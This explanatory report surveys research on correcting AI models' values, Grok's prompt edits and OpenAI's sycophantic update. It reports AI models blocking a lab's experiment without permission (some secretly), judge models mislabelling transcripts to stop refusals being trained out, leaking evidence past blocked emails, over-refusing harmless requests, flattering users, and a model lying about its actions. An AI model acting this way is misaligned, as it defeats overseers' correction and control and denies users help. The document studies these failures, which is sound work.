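Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules to match the length of the one with explanations. Both longer versions reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. Explanations worked better than subrules against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful act. In one Qwen model, explanations cut the rate of this failure from 20% to 2%, while subrules cut it to 12%. In the other, explanations cut it from 6% to 0%, and subrules to 2%. Explaining the values therefore helped, but much of the benefit came from saying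 more about what the rules require.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on something much simpler. They trained a small model to put its answers to maths questions in a box, then asked it questions that had nothing to do with maths. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, the rate rose to 94.5%. But a sentence that didn't mention boxes, and only described the question as one of a larger set, raised it to 62.5%. The researchers can't explain this. It suggests that some of the benefit of adding reasons could come from adding almost any text.

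*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) controls better for the effect of extra text. The researchers generated advice and stories from Claude's constitution, and matching texts from a handbook about careful work that contained no values. They used each collection to train a small set of added weights for open models. Training on the constitution texts made the models better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers, while training on the handbook texts made them worse, so the values in the text mattered. However, the study compares text with values to text without them, so it doesn't test whether reasons work better than examples.

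Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, compared models taught the same rules with and without a reason, and found that they behaved much alike. Some did slightly worse on a test of agentic misalignment than before they learned the rules. The study used one fairly small model and trained each version once, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Some of the improvement that Anthropic attributes to teaching reasons may come from the breadth of the training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded good behaviour in realistic conversations without first training the model on documents about principles. The conversations covered 15 traits, such as honesty and fairness, in 12 fields, and made up only 5% of the training data. The model scored better on 44 of 53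 independent tests than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement. A model whose added conversations were all about health still improved on 17 of 19 tests that weren't about health.

Correcting behaviour directly can also have broad effects, provided the examples require judgment. Anthropic's weakest correction used dilemmas with much the same structure, and this similarity may have been as much of a problem as the lack of reasons.

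### Whether the teaching lasts

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the documents survived reinforcement learning. But that training was also meant to make the model harmless, so it was an easy test of whether the benefit would last.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a harder test from March 2026. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, then gave it reasoning training in maths and coding, with no safety training. The documents improved its answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. On realistic chat tests, it mostly did no better than a model trained on documents about AIs that behave badly, and on agent tests neither model differed from one that had seen no such documents. The documents were fictional scenarios that didn't specify the model's own character,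 so this isn't a direct failure to replicate Anthropic's result, but it does show that training on many stories about well-behaved AIs isn't enough on its own.

de la Fuente and Conmy tested how well models released by Li and colleagues held up. They trained them further on harmless requests unrelated to the correction. At the worst point, the model that had only had fine-tuning lost 88% of its improvement on agentic misalignment. The model that had first learned from documents lost 39%. They ran each test only once, but the difference is large, and it favours the documents. It also means that even the better method lost a good part of its effect to ordinary training.

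A model can also appear to accept a principle that doesn't guide what it learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used documents to teach a model that exploiting flawed tests was acceptable. They hoped this would stop misbehaviour from spreading if the model later learned to exploit such tests. The model endorsed the idea when asked, even under challenge, but it still became broadly misaligned. A separate experiment that taught a new association worked as intended. Documents may therefore be better at adding a link between ideas than at breaking one, which removing a tilt often requires.

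### A broader change to check

Side effects are harder to define when a developer sets out to improve a model's whole character, because a change in its candour, caution or patience may be intended. The developer still has reason to check for unwanted changes. In Liu, Bhatia and colleagues' experiments with 66 values from the same constitution, training on one value often weakened others, so training on a document full of good values won't necessarily strengthen all of them.

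The most obvious side effect is greater caution. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model refused 2.7% of requests in everyday conversations, up from 1.5%. It also did significantly worse on 3 of the 53 tests, although its scores in science, maths and coding held steady or improved. Lowet and Kurzeja's method had much larger side effects. At the strength that worked well against misuse, it raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points in tests designed to provoke such refusals. Coding and tool use also got worse, while general knowledge and maths barely changed.

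Some of the damage comes from which model writes the training examples. de la Fuente and Conmy found that Li and colleagues' models had become worse at hard science questions, which the original study hadn't tested. They blame training on answers written by a different model, Claude. Mixing in the Qwen model's own answers to ordinary requests recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the correction. Training on those answers afterwards also recovered the accuracy but weakened the correction.

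Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted both of Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on advice conversations improved results on four kinds of unfamiliar test, and training on documents helped on most of them. The final versions left the model's abilities mostly unchanged. But the team spent weeks on attempts at document training that failed and often severely reduced the model's abilities. Starting from a base model and mixing the new conversations with ordinary SFT data both seemed to help.

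The team also trained the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every example of this looked reasonable, but the training data included too few requests that needed no clarification, so the model learned to ask all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" The charity's developer could make the same mistake. If every training conversation warns against favouring cities, the model may start lecturing staff about location when they only want help with a budget. Google DeepMind now has a language model search batches of training examples for patterns and count how often each one occurs, which can catch such problems before training.

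### Failures that remained in summer 2026

Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests of agentic misalignment. Lynch and colleagues looked for remaining failures by building new simulated workplaces and adjusting them until models misbehaved. Their figures therefore show that a failure can happen, but don't reliably measure how often it happens in real use.

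In several of the failures, the model seems too confident in a moral judgment. In one simulation, an AI lab planned an experiment that might stop a model from expressing objections to its own treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Claude models told the team what they had done, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did it secretly in 11 of 20 runs. In another simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company had published a misleading safety result. When the company blocked its emails to outsiders, Claude gave a frightened employee evidence and helped her word a question about the result. She posted the question in a private channel shared with safety researchers at other labs.

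The failure most relevant to correcting a tilt involves models acting as judges. Lynch and colleagues showed Claude models 18 transcripts in which another Claude model refused an instruction to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judge only had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. But the prompt added that Anthropic would use transcripts labelled "no" to train such refusals out of future models.

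| Judge | Wrong labels when the correct label would discourage refusals | Wrong labels when the incorrect label would discourage refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were the same in both columns, so the stated consequence must have changed the labels. In some cases the model identified the correct label in its written reasoning, then rejected it because of what the training would do. Judges from other companies gave wrong labels in at most about 14% of cases under the first condition, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models are especially likely to care about.

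This doesn't show that teaching principles caused the interference. Lynch and colleagues didn't compare versions of one model with and without that training, and models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also interfered with the lab's experiment. The constitution tells Claude to raise concerns or decline before doing anything more drastic, so the Claude models were failing to follow part of what Anthropic had taught them. Still, a model that has learned to care about a rule's purpose has more grounds for deciding that the rule doesn't apply.

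A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but about three quarters of its responses then contained no usable label, mostly because it declined to give one. Many of the studies of value tilts also use a model as a judge. A developer can check such a judge by having it score the same answers twice, telling it opposite things about how the scores will affect training, and seeing whether the scores change.

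## What happened when companies changed the values of chatbots already in use?

When a chatbot already in use shows an unwanted leaning, companies often start by editing its system prompt, because an edit can take effect within hours and retraining takes much longer. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly edited the instructions for its chatbot Grok, mostly pushing it to the political right, and after one of these edits Grok praised Adolf Hitler. OpenAI also used an instruction to limit ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025, but only as a stopgap while it restored an earlier version of the model.

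### Why companies edit the system prompt first

A system prompt is ordinary text, so a company can change it in minutes without training the model, and can restore the old text if something goes wrong. xAI changed Grok's instructions at least four times between 6 and 15 July 2025.

The effects are hard to confine because the same text comes before every conversation. If $s$ is the system prompt and $x$ is the user's request, the model gives each possible answer $y$ the probability

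$$\pi(y \mid s, x)$$

An edit to $s$ can therefore change the answer to any request, including requests its author never considered. An instruction also describes the desired behaviour in only a few words, and the model fills in the rest from associations it learned in training. Suppose the charity adds "Stand up for overlooked communities" to its system prompt. The model might then choose more evenly between city and countryside projects. But it might also stop pointing out serious flaws in countryside proposals, since people who stand up for a community don't usually list its faults.

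### Personas and bias

Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested how much instructions change behaviour they don't target. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small Llama model and DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as someone with a high or low level of one personality trait, such as agreeableness or conscientiousness, and compared each persona with the same model's default behaviour.

The models generally showed the requested trait when they filled in a personality questionnaire, but their other traits changed too. The researchers divided each of these other changes by the change in the requested trait. If a persona meant to raise agreeableness raises it by 2 units and honesty by 1, the ratio for honesty is 0.5. They compared these ratios with how the same traits vary together in about 26,000 people. When the researchers asked for a low level of a trait, the pattern broadly resembled the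 human one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.55 in all three models. When they asked for a high level, the similarity ranged from −0.29 to about 0. So a developer can't assume that asking for a kinder model will also produce a more honest one, even if kind people tend to be honest.

Earlier research had suggested that agreeable and honest personas could make a model less biased, which would be a very cheap correction. Feng and colleagues checked this with questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so that the correct response is always "unknown". If $A$ is the share of correct answers and $S$ is the share of errors that match a stereotype, the bias score is

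$$100 \times (1 - A)(2S - 1)$$

A model that is wrong 40% of the time, with three quarters of its errors matching the stereotype, would have a bias score of 20. Without a persona, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 on gender and race but 70 on physical appearance. None of the twelve personas reduced bias consistently, and some made it much worse. When the Llama model played a dishonest character, it scored 100 on both physical appearance and social class.

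The researchers also had the models continue sentences about people from different groups, and scored how positive each continuation was. They measured unequal treatment as the average gap in score between pairs of groups. If three groups score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the average is 0.2. Adding 0.2 to every group's score would leave that average unchanged. In most cases, the personas had roughly this effect, making the continuations more positive without changing the average gap much. GPT-4o-mini was the main exception. Several personas narrowed its racial gap by about 0.10, and several widened its religious gap by about as much.

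This evidence for the paper's claim that personas redistribute bias is fairly thin. Only a small minority of the 144 comparisons showed a reliable change, and about seven would do so by chance alone. All of a model's personas are also compared with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline could produce several apparent changes at once. The safer conclusion is that these short personality descriptions changed the models' tone without reliably making them fairer. Feng and colleagues note that longer instructions or fine-tuning might do more.

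### xAI's changes to Grok

Musk and his supporters considered some of Grok's answers too "woke" and thought this tilt needed correcting. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how, in 2025, xAI changed the instructions for the public version of Grok on the social network X.

| Date | Instructions | What Grok did |
|---|---|---|
| May | An employee adds a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa without approval | Repeats the claim in public until xAI disables the instruction |
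| 6 July | xAI tells Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers | Praises Hitler within days and calls itself "MechaHitler"; xAI apologises and temporarily withdraws the instruction |
| 11 July | xAI tells Grok to be more independent and not to trust mainstream media blindly | Says there are only two genders, having said on 8 July that there are "potentially infinite" ones |
| 15 July | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers | – |

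The New York Times tested these changes by sending 41 political questions directly to Grok with the system prompts from different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses, which runs without xAI's political instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

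The Times asked Grok the same questions with different prompts, so its results are good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's politics. They don't show which words in the prompts were responsible. The Decoder concludes that the slant came from deliberate editorial choices, but a deliberate instruction can have effects that its author didn't intend, and xAI presumably didn't want Grok to praise Hitler.

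The cause of the extremist posts is less certain. They appeared within days of the instruction to be "politically incorrect", and xAI withdrew that instruction, so the company evidently thought the instruction had at least partly caused them. The character explanation makes this plausible, because some people who call themselves politically incorrect use the phrase to excuse open racism, though many are just blunt. However, Grok was replying to other people's posts on X, which could also have influenced it, and withdrawing an instruction after an incident isn't a controlled test of its effect.

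xAI's motives are also partly a matter of inference. In June, a user complained that Grok had said right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the prompt from 6 July, Grok instead told the Times that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. Right-wing attacks could be deadlier even if left-wing ones were more common, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other, but they leave a very different impression. The timing suggests that Musk's complaint led to the new instruction, though it doesn't prove it.

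The July instructions left much of Grok's lean on social issues in place. They were also too broad, and probably contributed to behaviour far worse than the lean.

### From Grok 3 to Grok 4.3

Grok's politics have kept changing, but outsiders can't tell what caused the more recent shift. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compares Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed their views on abortion over several messages, asked whether it should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. A judge model scored any position Grok took from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

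Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had pressed it twice. When it did, it strongly favoured the user's side, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservative users, averaging 3.6 with moderate conservatives and 0.8 with strong ones. But it no longer moved towards liberal users, and its answers to them averaged between 3.9 and 4.7.

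A single bias score would not have shown most of this. If every refusal counts as a neutral 5, the overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72. A developer checking an update for political side effects should therefore look at how often the model answers each kind of user and what it tells them, as well as its average position.

According to the audit, the data show that Grok's behaviour changed, "not why". xAI may have intended the change, or it may have been a side effect of other training. The trend fits Musk's public statements, but that is only circumstantial evidence. The comparison also relies on one judge model and on older conversations that weren't part of the preregistered study. Grok 3 took a position with strongly conservative users only twice, so its average for them means little. Outsiders can't collect more data because Grok 3 is no longer available.

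The same audit found that adapting to users made Grok 4.3 less accurate on climate change. When it knew nothing about the user, its answers scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus. With strongly sceptical users the score fell to 6.8, whereas GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral all stayed above 9.8. About a quarter of Grok's answers to sceptics said the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. The comparison between the two releases focuses on abortion, so it isn't clear whether Grok 3 had the same problem.

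### A slant traced to one guideline

The cause of a tilt is much easier to establish when a company publishes its chatbot's instructions. X has an "Explain this post" button, which asks Grok to add context to a post. The prompt behind it is public and contains four guidelines on what makes a good response. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) used this prompt to test Grok 4.1 on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok explained each post five times, with three claims per explanation, and a judge model classified the resulting 1,170 claims.

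Grok supported the writer's side in 35% of its claims about pro-choice posts and in a majority of its claims about pro-life posts. The researchers measured this gap as "support bias", the pro-life share minus the pro-choice share, which would be 0 for a tool that treated both sides alike. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, they estimated Grok's support bias at 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

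They then reran the test, leaving out one guideline at a time. One guideline told Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is slang, popular on the online right, for being unapologetic about an opinion.) Including this guideline raised the support bias by 20 points. Without it, the remaining bias was small enough to be due to chance. It was the only guideline that significantly increased both the support bias and Grok's tendency to contradict pro-choice posts more often than pro-life ones.

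This study gives much stronger evidence about cause than the comparison between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, because only the guidelines varied. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so its effect probably comes from what Grok associates with the wording. But the study covers only one topic and 78 posts, and it doesn't explain Grok's behaviour elsewhere.

Deleting the guideline worked because the guideline had caused the slant, but adding an instruction can be less effective when the cause lies elsewhere. Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked nine models from other companies to draft or improve posts on contested topics, and told them to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Every model still pushed opinions in a consistent direction on at least some topics. For example, one Gemma model made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

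Even a small push can add up on a social network, because people read and respond to each other's edited posts. In the researchers' mathematical model, each person's opinion combines their original view, which has weight $\lambda$, with the opinions they see around them. The AI changes each opinion that people see, keeping a share $m$ of it and replacing the rest with a fixed opinion of its own. If the AI edits everyone's posts and people influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually shifts by

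$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

times as much as a single round of editing would shift it. With $\lambda$ = 0.3 and $m$ = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. In simulations based on part of the real Twitter network, where 60% of people used a Gemma model to edit their posts, it reached 8.9. Real people don't update their opinions this neatly, so the exact multipliers shouldn't be taken too seriously. They do show why a company might worry about a slant that hardly anyone would notice in a single post.

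### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o whose training had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's update to ChatGPT combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

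Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.2 and 1.0. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.68. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.68, even though neither signal has changed and nobody has rewarded flattery on purpose. The preferred answer switches once the main signal's share drops below two thirds, so a change that looks harmless alone could lead to flattery when a developer combines it with others.

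OpenAI calls this account an early assessment and says that each change "may have" contributed. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests didn't stop the launch. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But the trial's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so a model that had learned to please users would do well. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting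 the automated tests and user trials over the experts.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt late that night, which it says mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say how much sycophancy remained while the edited prompt was in place, so readers can't tell from its account how well the edit worked.

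OpenAI also promised to let people choose from several default personalities, because one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. This was sensible, but the reward for one later personality, Nerdy, helped spread the goblin habit to the rest of ChatGPT. Changing the default also drew complaints, with some users finding GPT-5.1 overfamiliar.

### What each repair can undo

An instruction, a rollback and retraining suit different kinds of fault.

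| Repair | What it can undo | What may remain or go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | A tilt that an instruction caused, such as the slant in X's explanations | A tilt from training may only weaken, and new wording can affect unrelated answers |
| Roll back to an earlier model | Everything the update changed in the model, including side effects that nobody has noticed | The earlier model's faults return, and users lose the update's improvements |
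| Retrain | A tilt in the weights, even one that every earlier version had | Other values can change, and the tilt can survive in untested contexts |

A large advantage of rollback is that the developer doesn't need to know the cause of the problem. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o before it knew what had gone wrong. Suppose the charity's model started favouring city projects after an update in June. Going back to the May version would remove the new tilt, along with any other unwanted changes from the update. But if the model has always favoured cities, the charity has no better version to go back to.

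Rollback also can't undo the effects of answers a model has already given. Some users may have acted on bad advice in the days the sycophantic GPT-4o was live. If a company has collected a faulty model's answers as training data, the fault can reappear in a later model, as it did with the goblins.

Instructions are most useful as a stopgap because they take effect faster than a rollback. However, they may only suppress a fault, as OpenAI's instruction against goblins did in Codex. Before adding one, the developer should check whether an existing instruction is causing the problem, since deleting it is likely to be safer than adding another to counteract it. Retraining is the only one of these repairs that can remove an old tilt from the weights, but it is slower and carries the risks found in controlled experiments.

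### Stopping a release instead

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if it couldn't measure them precisely. In September 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two respects: it was more deceptive about which actions it had and hadn't taken, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

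These faults are more serious than a political slant, but they are also unintended changes that came with a more capable model. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's training for capability caused them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model wasn't reliable enough to release. The company decided to work on the safety of future models instead, and on 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next Astra model. Users therefore waited only a few weeks longer for a new model and never had to use the faulty one.

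A developer can only block a release over a fault that someone notices. OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, but in April 2025 the only warning about sycophancy was that a few testers felt something was off. A developer could check for a value tilt before launch by having several kinds of user ask the old and new models the same contested questions, then comparing the answers each group gets. That test would have revealed the change in how Grok treated liberal users, even though its average position had barely moved.
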